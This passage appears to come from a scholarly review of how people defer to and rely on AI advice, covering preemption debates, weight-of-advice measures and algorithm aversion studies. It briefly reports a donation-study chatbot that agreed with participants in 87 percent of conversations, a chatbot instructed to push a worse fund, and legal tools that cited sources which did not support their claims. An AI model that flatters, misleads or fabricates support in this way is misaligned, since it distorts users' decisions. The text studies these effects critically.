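Lackey and Grundmann disagree more sharply about advice that seems absurd. If a trusted pastor says that women are morally inferior to men, Lackey argues, preemption removes the evidence a listener needs to reject the claim. Grundmann replies that the listener can still use evidence from outside the pastor's field, such as a contradiction in what he says or the disagreement of other experts, but can't reject the claim merely because it seems false to her. He defends this restriction with true statements that sound absurd. For example, if a rope fits tightly around the equator and someone adds 12 metres to it, the rope could stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people guess almost zero.

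The rope example shows that a feeling of absurdity can mislead, but the feeling is still some evidence for a person who rarely finds experts absurd and is usually right when she does. Jäger notes that the outside checks may be missing in a community where everyone trusts the same bad authorities. Lackey had raised this problem with the example of a woman brought up among white supremacists, who could conscientiously judge them to be her best guides. Jäger's definition of authority excludes them because they are not better placed than she is, but he concedes that this won't help her find that out. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey extends her criticism to later versions of preemption. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version that permits disagreement with authorities in a limited range of cases.

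Keren's own case for preemption is that trust requires it. Someone who checks a speaker's claim against all the other evidence as a precaution is, on this view, like a parent who installs cameras to watch the babysitter: neither really trusts the other person. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, and that the argument leaves open whether such complete trust is rational. His reply seems right, particularly for machines, which can't be hurt by distrust and aren't entitled to trust.

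### How much weight an estimate should get

With yes-or-no questions, the user's view changes only her confidence unless it is strong enough to overturn the machine's answer. With numbers, it can change the answer itself. Suppose a driver thinks a trip will take 40 minutes and her app's estimate is 30. Let *h* be the spread (standard deviation) of her errors, *a* the spread of the app's errors, and *r* the correlation between them. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight on the app that minimises the average squared error is

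(h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2r·h·a).

A weight of 0 leaves her estimate at 40, and a weight of 1 moves it to 30. The table gives results for *h* = 10 minutes and *a* = 5 minutes.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the app | Combined estimate (minutes) | Spread of its errors (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 32 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 31.25 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 26.7 | 4.5 |

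At a correlation of 0.5, the driver should replace her estimate completely, because her error is then the app's error plus unrelated noise of her own, and her estimate contains nothing useful that the app's lacks. She is like the user who imperfectly remembers what the machine taught her. Replacement is right whenever *r* equals *a* divided by *h*. Above that, the best weight on the app's estimate is greater than 1, so she should move past it, away from her own. This works because when two sources share most of their errors and hers are larger, the gap between the estimates indicates which way both are off.

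The total evidence view therefore covers every degree to which advice can replace the user's own reasons, including full replacement. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, likewise find that the benefit of AI assistance depends partly on what the AI adds to what the person already knows. They also study correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping sources as independent.

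But users rarely know *h*, *a* or *r*, which gives preemption a practical advantage. If the errors are independent and the driver adopts the app's estimate, the spread of her errors is 5 minutes, compared with 4.5 under the best weighting of the two estimates. If she averages the two, it is 5.6. Someone who knows only that the machine is twice as accurate as she is therefore loses little by copying it, and does worse by giving both estimates equal weight.

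### Lange's account of deference to AI

Lange applies this debate to machines that are epistemic authorities. He uses "AI preemptionism" for the view that such a machine's output should replace the user's own reasons. He argues that three of the standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI. The view still has some appeal, since a narrow system may be more accurate than any expert and doesn't get tired.

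One objection to replacing the user's own reasons with advice is that authorities miss things. A user impressed by a system's record may assume it has already considered whatever she knows, even when it had no access to that information. Another is Lackey's worry about corrupt communities. Algorithms help select what people see and believe, often invisibly, and Lange thinks AI systems lack the hesitation and accessible reasoning that can expose a bad human authority. The last objection is that the user gives up her own reasons. A doctor who defers to a colleague can often reconstruct the colleague's reasoning, but a doctor who defers to an opaque classifier replaces her own reasoning with only a label.

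The last objection is the most convincing, at least for systems that return a bare result. The claim about hesitation applies less well to chatbots, which often hedge and sometimes contradict themselves. The worry that people will overestimate a system is about how they are likely to apply preemption, and a defender could reply that they should apply it more carefully. Grundmann's version already requires users to keep any evidence they have reason to think the expert lacks. That defence is weaker if users regularly misjudge what a system has considered, but Lange does not measure how often they do.

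His alternative is a total evidence view, on which the AI's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice, he recommends that a user defer unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain for which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
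- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

If any of these conditions holds, she should withhold or reconsider her deference. The driver near the school meets the fourth condition, and so does the woman with kidney disease until she tells the chatbot about it. Lange says a user can give the AI her reasons and ask for a new assessment, or weigh them herself.

A view on which users defer by default is hard to distinguish from Grundmann's preemption. Grundmann also leaves room for evidence the expert hasn't considered, disagreement among experts and claims outside the expert's field. Evidence of recurring errors would undermine the grounds for treating a source as an expert. If a user faces a yes-or-no question and none of Lange's conditions holds, both views imply that she should accept the machine's answer, so the word "contributory" in Lange's definition doesn't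 affect which answer she accepts.

A user who keeps considering her own view will still trust some of the machine's answers more than others, and she will sometimes settle on a different number. She can also notice when the machine gets worse. In the earlier example she disagreed with it on 34 questions out of 100. If its accuracy fell to 50 percent, she would disagree on 50, and the increase would be a warning even if nobody told her the right answers. Grundmann's version rules out this use of her judgement, because he holds that reasons an expert has displaced can't count against the expert. Lange wants users to keep assessing a system's reliability, which he hopes will also stop professionals from losing their skills.

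Lange's fourth condition needs a threshold. The user in the example was right 70 percent of the time, independently of the machine, so she plausibly had reasons it lacked, yet she did best by adopting its answer. With equal priors and independent errors, she should go against a machine that is 90 percent reliable only when her own evidence on that occasion is more than 90 percent reliable. A barrier across the road is strong enough evidence for that, unlike a vague memory that one road is usually quicker.

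### Broken legs and closed bridges

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case of evidence that a formula leaves out. Suppose a formula predicts very well whether a certain man will go to the cinema in a given week. Someone who learns that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however accurate it has been, and predict that he will stay at home. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it.

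The driver is in the same position if her app recommends a route over a bridge that she saw barricaded ten minutes ago. The app's record at estimating traffic is no reason to think the bridge has reopened. If she saw the barriers last week, she has much less reason to reject the route, because the app may have more recent information.

A broken leg is a good reason for an exception because it is easy to verify and clearly affects the prediction. Most reasons for departing from a formula are less clear. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote that clinicians who were free to override statistical predictions found too many exceptions and made more wrong changes than right ones.

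This is easy to do because a machine that is 90 percent accurate gives only 10 wrong answers in 100. A user who overrides it 20 times will reject at least 10 right answers, so even if she catches every error, she does no better than if she had always followed it. Lackey's policy of following the expert except when one knows the expert is wrong can't fail in this way, because an expert whom one knows to be wrong is in fact wrong. But people can feel certain about things they don't know, and in practice they have to decide by how certain they feel.

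In an online experiment reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), participants forecast demand for 20 products. They could see an algorithm's predictions and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers expected them to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights for every product, whether or not they had extra information about it. Participants did lean towards this "naïve advice weighting", and it increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

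People who always give an algorithm's advice the same weight can rely on it too much in some cases and too little in others. Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas each week, and a shop manager always settles on the midpoint between its prediction and hers. One week she predicts 200 because she knows a festival is coming to town, and she settles on 150, which is too low if the festival does double sales. The next week she predicts 140 on a hunch and settles on 120, although she had no good reason to depart from 100.

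The formula for estimates leads to the same conclusion if the manager applies it separately to each case. If errors are independent, with a spread of 10 for the manager and 5 for the machine, the best weight on the machine is 0.8. If private information cuts her error spread to 2.5 on one occasion, the best weight falls to 0.2, so any single weight used on both occasions will be wrong on at least one of them.

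In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants which information the algorithm used, but not how it worked. Prediction error fell by 25 percent because people could better judge when to depart from the algorithm. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction. This reduced error by 34 percent.

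*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* provides a mathematical argument for a similar approach. It proposes asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information the algorithm doesn't use, rather than asking for their own forecast. In the paper's models, this leads to more accurate predictions because human judgement contains random error. For example, a manager who forecasts umbrella sales from scratch has to estimate both ordinary demand and the effect of a festival the algorithm doesn't account for, and she may make mistakes about ordinary demand that the algorithm wouldn't. She avoids those mistakes if she estimates only the festival's effect and leaves the rest to the algorithm.

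These findings support a middle course between preemption and constant weighing, at least for forecasts like these. The user starts from the machine's answer and departs from it only to account for a specific factor it left out, and only as far as that factor warrants. To do this she has to know what the machine considered, which navigation apps seldom make clear. If the driver's app listed live traffic speeds and reported closures among its inputs, but not school hours, she could see that its six-minute saving didn't account for the children about to cross the exit road.

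## How deference and reliance are measured

Psychologists measure the influence of advice on numerical estimates by how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice. Suppose the shop manager expects to sell 100 umbrellas next week, sees that the algorithm predicts 140, and settles on 120. She has moved halfway to the algorithm's prediction, so she has given its advice a weight of 0.5. For questions with two possible answers, researchers count how often people switch to the advice and how often switching makes them right.

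Both methods measure reliance. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate a source. In recent experiments on donations and investments, these ratings poorly predicted how much advice changed people's decisions.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The weight of advice comes from the judge-advisor experiment. The judge is the person making the estimate, and the advisor is the person or algorithm that supplies another one. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, describe the usual steps:

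1. The judge makes a numerical estimate, for instance of the distance between two cities.
2. The judge sees the advisor's estimate.
3. The judge makes a final estimate. Some experimenters pay for accuracy.

The experimenter then calculates

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

For the manager, the weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.5. A judge who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and one who adopts it has a weight of 1.

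The first estimate helps with cases like the driver who takes the recommended exit because she wanted petrol anyway. If she had chosen that exit before the app displayed its route, an observer would know that the app hadn't changed her mind. The method still doesn't isolate deference completely. Some people revise an estimate because they have had more time to think, and experimenters can check for this by asking another group to estimate twice without advice. It is harder to rule out that the advice reminded the manager of something she already knew, such as a forecast of rain.

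The formula works badly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the algorithm predicts 101 and the manager settles on 104 because she has remembered the rain, her weight is 4. If nine colleagues each have a weight of 0.3, her four-umbrella change raises the group's average from 0.3 to 0.67. If the algorithm predicts exactly 100, her own first estimate, the formula divides by zero. The agreement may still make her a good deal more confident in her order, but the weight of advice doesn't measure changes in confidence.

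Weights can also be negative or greater than 1. A manager who lowers an estimate from 100 to 90 after seeing the prediction of 140 has a weight of −0.25, and one who raises it to 150 has a weight of 1.25. Moving past the advice is sometimes the best response, so a weight above 1 isn't necessarily an error.

An average weight can hide very different behaviour. A group average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the group adopted it and the other half ignored it. The experiment also typically gives people advice they didn't ask for, so a man who never opens a navigation app might give its estimate a weight of 0.4 in a laboratory, though it has no influence on him in daily life. A woman who asks a chatbot before forming a view has no first estimate, so the formula cannot measure her reliance, even if she accepts every answer.

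### A third to a half of the way

Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 129 independent datasets, covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32 percent of the way to the advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality (for example, a novice), 37 percent when it was neutral (such as another participant) and 48 percent when it suggested high quality (such as an expert).

The suggested quality of the advice was the only factor that independently predicted the overall weight. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture had no detectable effect. When the description was neutral, people took more advice on subjective or uncertain matters than on questions with a definite answer. Results also varied between experiments. For example, a group of Australian students estimating rents gave advice a weight of 0.43, while Dutch students estimating coffee sales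 gave it 0.68.

Egocentric discounting is psychologists' term for giving too much weight to one's own estimate. Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of 50 percent on advice as rational, which is correct if the judge and the advisor are equally accurate and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If their accuracy differs, the weights found in the meta-analysis may be too low for experts, at 48 percent, and too high for novices, at 32 percent. With independent errors, the best weight is 80 percent for an expert whose errors have half the spread of the judge's, and 20 percent for a novice whose errors have twice the spread. The 16-point gap in the meta-analysis looks small compared with this 60-point gap, although the experimenters' descriptions of the advisors may not have matched the quality of the advice.

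The researchers searched the databases in February 2020, before chatbots became common. Their figures provide a baseline for judging claims about automated advice. For example, if people move 35 percent of the way towards an algorithm's estimate, that doesn't by itself show algorithm aversion, because they move about as far towards an unknown person's estimate.

### Appropriate reliance

On a yes-or-no question, a person can keep her first answer or switch to the machine's, but she can't move partway between them. Researchers can therefore look at the questions on which the two answers differ, because exactly one of them must be right. Reliance is appropriate if she ends with the correct answer. Switching to a wrong answer is over-reliance, and keeping a wrong one is under-reliance.

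Suppose a user and a machine disagree on 100 questions, and the machine is right on 70 of them.

| | User switches | User holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right (70) | 50 right answers | 20 wrong answers (under-reliance) |
| Machine wrong (30) | 15 wrong answers (over-reliance) | 15 right answers |

The user gets 65 answers right, 50 by switching to the machine's answer and 15 by keeping her own. She would have gotten 70 right by always following the machine.

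She held out 35 times. Each time she was right, she gained one answer compared with following the machine, and each time she was wrong, she lost one. She gained 15 and lost 20, which left her 5 behind. In general, if she holds out on *n* questions and is right on a share *p* of them, the difference from always following is

*pn* − (1 − *p*)*n* = (2*p* − 1)*n*.

This is positive only if *p* is greater than one half. On two-option questions, then, rejecting the advice improves accuracy only if the user is right in more than half the cases where she rejects it. The user in the example was right in 15 of 35 such cases, or 43 percent.

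Her first answers were right on only 30 of the 100 disagreements, but she could still have beaten the machine by keeping her own answer less often. If she had kept it on only the 20 questions where she felt surest, and been right on 12 of them, she would have finished with 74 right answers.

She had some ability to detect the machine's errors, since she rejected half of its wrong answers but only 29 percent of its right ones. If she had rejected 35 answers at random, she could have expected to get 56 questions right. Her mistake was to act on doubts that were too weak, much like the clinicians who found too many exceptions to statistical predictions.

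The threshold of one half assumes two options and equally bad mistakes. With five options, the user and the machine can disagree and both be wrong. If she keeps her own answer on 10 such questions and is right on 4, while the machine is right on 3, she does better than if she had switched, although she is right less than half the time. The threshold can fall much further when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as doing a needless biopsy, a doctor who suspects cancer where the machine doesn't should keep her own judgment if she is right in more than one such case in eleven.

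The four outcomes leave out questions where the user and the machine agreed from the start, including those where both were wrong. Counting the outcomes also requires a known right answer. A test on old medical scans can have one, but a decision about how much to give to charity usually doesn't.

### Being right by luck

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, object that this kind of test shows whether reliance matches correctness but not what the reliance is based on. One user may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence for it, and another because the interface encourages her to accept whatever appears. Both fall in the same cell of the table, though only the first had good grounds for accepting the answer.

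In a single case, the match can be luck. Someone who tosses a coin in each of the 100 disagreements can expect to choose correctly in 50 of them. Over many cases, the table would show that she was guessing, because she would switch equally often whether the machine was right or wrong. A user who follows a misleading cue is harder to detect. Suppose she accepts long answers and rejects short ones, and the machine's correct answers happen to be longer in the test. She will score well, but if an update makes every answer long, she will accept the wrong ones too. No one could have predicted this from her score. An experimenter could detect her reliance on length beforehand by varying length and correctness separately.

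Karnatak and colleagues call deference informed when it rests on accurate signs of reliability, misinformed when those signs are misleading, and uninformed when users accept an answer because that is easiest. They argue that a user's reliance is warranted only if the system communicates its limits, lets the user inspect and contest the basis of its answers, and doesn't discount what particular users or communities know.

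The objection to equating correct behaviour with warranted reliance is sound, but the proposed conditions are less convincing as a general requirement. The shopkeeper has excellent grounds for relying on his calculator, although he can't inspect its workings. Karnatak and colleagues are mainly concerned with generative AI in high-stakes professional work, where good evidence about a particular answer is harder to get. They cite an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which three legal research tools hallucinated on between 17 and 33 percent of queries, sometimes by citing real sources that didn't support the claim. A lawyer who accepted every answer without checking it would avoid hallucinations at least two-thirds of the time, but she wouldn't know which answers contained them.

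The framework has no scoring method yet, as Karnatak and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers who want to know why a user relied on an answer therefore have to combine outcome counts with other evidence, such as whether the user opened the sources or noticed a planted error.

### When trust and behaviour come apart

Researchers can test whether advice changes what people do even when a decision has no right answer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. They randomly assigned participants to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or decide without advice. Participants who got advice stated a non-binding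 preference before the discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including those who served as advisors.

Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisors by 0.92 standard deviations, a large difference, and as more rational and more convincing. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Adjusting for participants' initial preferences did not reveal a difference between the chatbot and the human advisors either.

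The experiment doesn't rule out an effect from the chatbot. Donations in the chatbot group and the group without advice differed by £4.60, with a margin of error running from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. The Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence that these two groups gave the same amount, and stronger but still moderate evidence that the chatbot and the human advisors led to the same donations. Only 64 percent of those who talked to a person believed they had, but the donation result was the same when the researchers looked only at pairs who did believe it.

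People can also rely on a source they don't trust. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), reports on three experiments by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, with more than 1,250 participants. They could win or lose real money on investments, and most said beforehand that they preferred a human advisor. They made a provisional investment, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could then change the amount. In all three experiments, AI advice changed their investments about as much as human advice did. One experiment also measured trust. People who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human advisor, but AI advice didn't affect them any less.

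The investment experiments are closer to the judge-advisor method than the donation experiment is, because their main result is the change from each person's first decision. They did not test whether the advice was profitable or accurate, so they can't show whether participants relied on it too much.

Surveys also find a gap between trust and use, but it is easy to exaggerate. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had used AI. Only 3 percent of all adults trusted it "a great deal", but about three in ten had at least some confidence in it. The people who used it may largely have been among them, so the poll may not show widespread reliance without trust. The gap is clearer for professional advisers, because about eight in ten adults had at least some confidence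 in them but only a third of those who sought advice went to one. Price probably explains part of this, since a financial adviser can cost far more than a chatbot.

Reliance on personal advice is harder to study because the advice often isn't a number. Maier and colleagues cite *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), as evidence that many people report following a chatbot's advice. Such reports measure reliance less directly than a change from a recorded first decision does. A man who says he followed a chatbot's advice to talk to his boss may have intended to do it anyway. Luettgau and colleagues also found that the advice did not improve people's well-being, so a high rate of following advice doesn't show that the advice is good.

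Trading records let researchers study reliance without depending on investors' memories. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied American investors on a wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. She could link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' later trades. Her supervisor, Gupta (2026), reports in *Your Portfolio on AI* that the data also covered accounts the investors had linked from other institutions.

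Baldinger compared changes in investors' portfolios after they adopted the assistant with changes in the portfolios of investors who had not adopted it by then. Adoption increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced what she calls return loss, the expected return investors give up by diversifying too little for the risk they take. That loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average and by 1.01 points for the less diversified portfolios.

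This is strong evidence of influence because the investors were using their own money, but how much of the change came from the advice itself is less certain. Investors chose when to start using the assistant, and someone who had just decided to diversify might have opened it to find out how. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between investors, but it can't fully rule out a change of mind just before adoption.

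### Why the results differ

Choosing an advisor and using its advice are separate decisions. In Musso and Kappes's experiment, trust was related to people's choice of advisor but not to their use of the advice. Musso and Kappes suggest that people dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation is sensible. For example, a woman who worries that AI will put people out of work may avoid asking a chatbot about her savings. But if she has already received its advice to spread her money over several funds, that worry gives her no reason to think the advice is wrong.

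The advice itself also matters. When advisors in the donation experiment named a sum, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisors' £35.90, so donations would have been much the same even if participants had followed the chatbot more closely. When the researchers asked the chatbot to make the donation decision itself, however, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation it adapted to the participants, and Maier and colleagues think this explains why its suggestions resembled those of other people.

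Advice that pushes firmly in one direction can have a large effect. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the experimenters told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell from 64 to 34 percent. Because one fund was always better, the fall measures over-reliance and not just influence. Maier and colleagues also cite work by Leib and colleagues in which advice to be dishonest increased dishonesty, whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

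Agreement can raise trust without changing a decision. The chatbot in the donation experiment endorsed what participants wanted to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors, and participants rated the more agreeable advisors as less manipulative. If someone plans to give £20 and the chatbot calls £20 a thoughtful choice, she may like it better and still give £20. Weight of advice is undefined here because the advice equals her first estimate. It also can't be calculated when the advisor names no sum, which happened in about a third of the chatbot conversations and two thirds of the human ones.

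Averages can also hide influence. Suppose one participant plans to give £10 and another £60, and an advisor recommends £35 to both. If each moves halfway toward the recommendation, they give £22.50 and £47.50. Both have a weight of advice of 0.5, but the average donation stays at £35. Advice can therefore influence many individuals without changing the average donation, though the chatbot's tendency to agree makes a large hidden effect less likely.

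In Baldinger's study, the average showed a shift towards index funds because the changes were in one direction. Her trading records don't show whether the investors who trusted the assistant most were the ones who changed their portfolios. To find out, a researcher would need to ask investors about their trust before they received the advice, since those who had already acted on it might rate the assistant highly to justify their trades.

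## When people prefer advice from a machine and when from a person

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than comparable advice from a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Each term comes from a well-known set of experiments. The experiments on aversion studied people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes, while those on appreciation mostly studied people who knew only that the advice came from an algorithm, so their seemingly contradictory results may be compatible.

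### Losing confidence after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey imagine a driver who leaves his usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug off such a mistake if it were their own, but many would hesitate to use a navigation device again if it had chosen the detour.

The researchers ran five experiments to test whether people treat algorithms more harshly. In one, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They and a statistical model used the same information, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well real former students had done compared with their classmates. Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers, some watched the model make 15 predictions, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their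 own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

Neither the model nor the participants predicted well, but in practice the model missed by an average of 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants who made predictions alongside it. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. The researchers found the same when participants predicted how American states ranked by airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. They also found it when participants chose between the model's predictions and somebody else's. Of those who saw both the model and a person make predictions, 83 percent saw the model do better. Even the people who saw it do better generally bet on it less often than people who had never seen it make predictions, although in one experiment this difference was not statistically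 significant.

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the largest airline experiment, with 1,036 people, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it could rank only about 6 that well. Participants who had watched it made a more accurate guess of about 15. But they also underestimated how much better it was than they were. Those who had seen both sets of predictions thought the model missed by 6.5 ranks on average and that they missed by 8.3, a gap of 1.8 ranks. The real gap was about 4, so the control group's guess of 3 was closer. People's choice between the model and their own predictions depended on this gap.

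Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If people did improve, that would be a good reason to forgive a person's mistakes but stop using a formula after it makes them. In the admissions experiment, however, people's average error was about 27 percentiles both during practice and in the round that counted.

### The same number with two labels

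In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, told them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them guess again. The true weight was 164. The weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance participants moved from their first guess toward the estimate, averaged 0.45 when they thought the estimate came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the estimate was an average of earlier participants' guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm.

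The result was similar for predictions of songs' chart positions (0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for people) and of how much one stranger would like another on a date (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected participants to give less weight to the algorithm than to other people.

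People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on the algorithm too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, participants gave a weight of 0.24 to one random person's estimate and 0.34 to an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. The best weight on the algorithm was close to 1, because the average of 314 guesses is usually far more accurate than a single guess.

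People were less likely to choose an algorithm over their own judgement than over someone else's. Using the airline task from the aversion experiments, Logg and colleagues found that 88 percent of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66 percent chose it over their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in oneself. This doesn't explain all of it, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found aversion when the alternative was someone else's prediction.

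| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Had people seen the algorithm's results? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Own or another participant's predictions | No | Most preferred the algorithm or were indifferent |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Own or another participant's predictions | Yes | Fewer chose the algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues, guessing weight | The same advice, attributed to people | No | Weight of 0.45 for the algorithm, 0.30 for people |
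| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Another participant's estimate | No | 88 percent chose the algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Own estimate | No | 66 percent chose the algorithm |

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 lay people with 70 professionals who worked on American national security and made forecasts more often in their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or people, which is better evidence that experts discount advice in general than that they dislike algorithms. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's. That difference rests on only three forecasts, though, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12 percent chance that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016, and one did so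 on 29 December.

In nearly all these experiments, the human advice came from an ordinary participant. People who prefer an algorithm to a stranger's guess about airline passengers may still prefer a doctor to an algorithm when they are ill.

### Objective tasks and unusual patients

*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports that people trust algorithms more with tasks that seem to depend on measurable facts than with tasks that seem to depend on intuition or personal opinion. The researchers placed advertisements for advice and counted clicks. For financial advice, 1.8 percent of people clicked when the adviser was human and 1.6 percent when it was an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1 and 0.5 percent.

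How objective a task seems depends partly on how someone describes it. Castelo and colleagues asked people to predict a stock index with an algorithm's help. On their measure, participants' reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 when the researchers described share prices as following numerical indicators, but 0.22 when the researchers described prices as driven by feelings and intuition. With the second description, reliance rose to 0.36 when participants first read that algorithms could make art and music and understand emotions. Since the task was the same, the change must have come from what people believed about the task and about algorithms.

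Either of two differences could explain why the dating advertisements seem to conflict with the dating experiment by Logg and colleagues, in which people gave the algorithm more weight. Participants in the experiment predicted a stranger's ratings on a scale from 1 to 100, whereas someone who clicks on a dating advertisement may want help with her own love life. The experiment also compared the algorithm with the opinion of 48 other people, who sound less qualified than a human adviser.

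Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) argue that people resist medical AI because of "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is distinctive about their own case. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

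A system that ignores unusual features would ignore them in every patient, so the finding about care for someone else suggests that people think their own case needs special attention more than other people's cases do. They are sometimes right, as the woman with kidney disease would be, but a chatbot can't tailor its advice to a general feeling of being different.

Critics pointed out that participants in these experiments preferred the AI when they knew it performed better than the human provider. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. In their view, patients weigh their resistance against other considerations, such as cost and performance. A patient who would choose a human doctor over an equally good AI may therefore still choose the AI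 if it is sufficiently better.

### A small amount of control

In a follow-up to the aversion experiments, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people adjust an algorithm's forecasts. They asked 288 participants to predict how high-school students had scored on a maths test, and told them that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose the model. The share was 76 percent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

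The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47 percent chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, compared with 71 percent when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent with a limit of 5 and 68 percent with a limit of 2. On average, people who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by only 5, and those who could move it by 2 moved it by 1.3.

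Participants seem to have valued having some say in the forecast more than being able to correct the model's mistakes. They didn't seem to care about the limit on their adjustments, even though a change of 2 percentiles can do little about an average error of 17.5. Being able to make limited changes usually made them more accurate, because more of them used the model and the limits kept their changes from making its forecasts much worse. Unlimited changes were riskier. In the airline task, 77 percent of participants chose the model when they could freely change 10 of its 20 forecasts, compared with 47 percent when they couldn't change it, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

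A token amount of control would presumably also make people more willing to use a bad algorithm. Being able to adjust the algorithm's output gives them no better evidence that they should rely on it.

### Three meta-analyses

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) tried to reconcile such findings in *Not all AI is created equal*, which combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. They report an average Cohen's *d* of −0.21, meaning that responses to AI were 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than responses to the human alternative. This is a small difference. If ratings of both are normally distributed with the same spread, a random rating of the human will be higher than a random rating of the AI about 56 percent of the time.

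The average combines very different results. Responses were most negative to robots and other AI with a physical body, and more negative in transport and public safety than in business. They became less negative over time, especially when people judged AI's competence and performance, and aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. Aversion was also weaker in experiments that more closely resembled real life, so Zehnle and colleagues think researchers' methods produced some of the resistance reported in earlier studies.

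*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) is a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people favour AI only if they think that it is more capable than humans at a task and that the task doesn't need a personal approach. Coders rated each study's setting on both points (MIT Sloan, *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*). People favoured AI where both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and humans in all other cases (*d* = −0.50).

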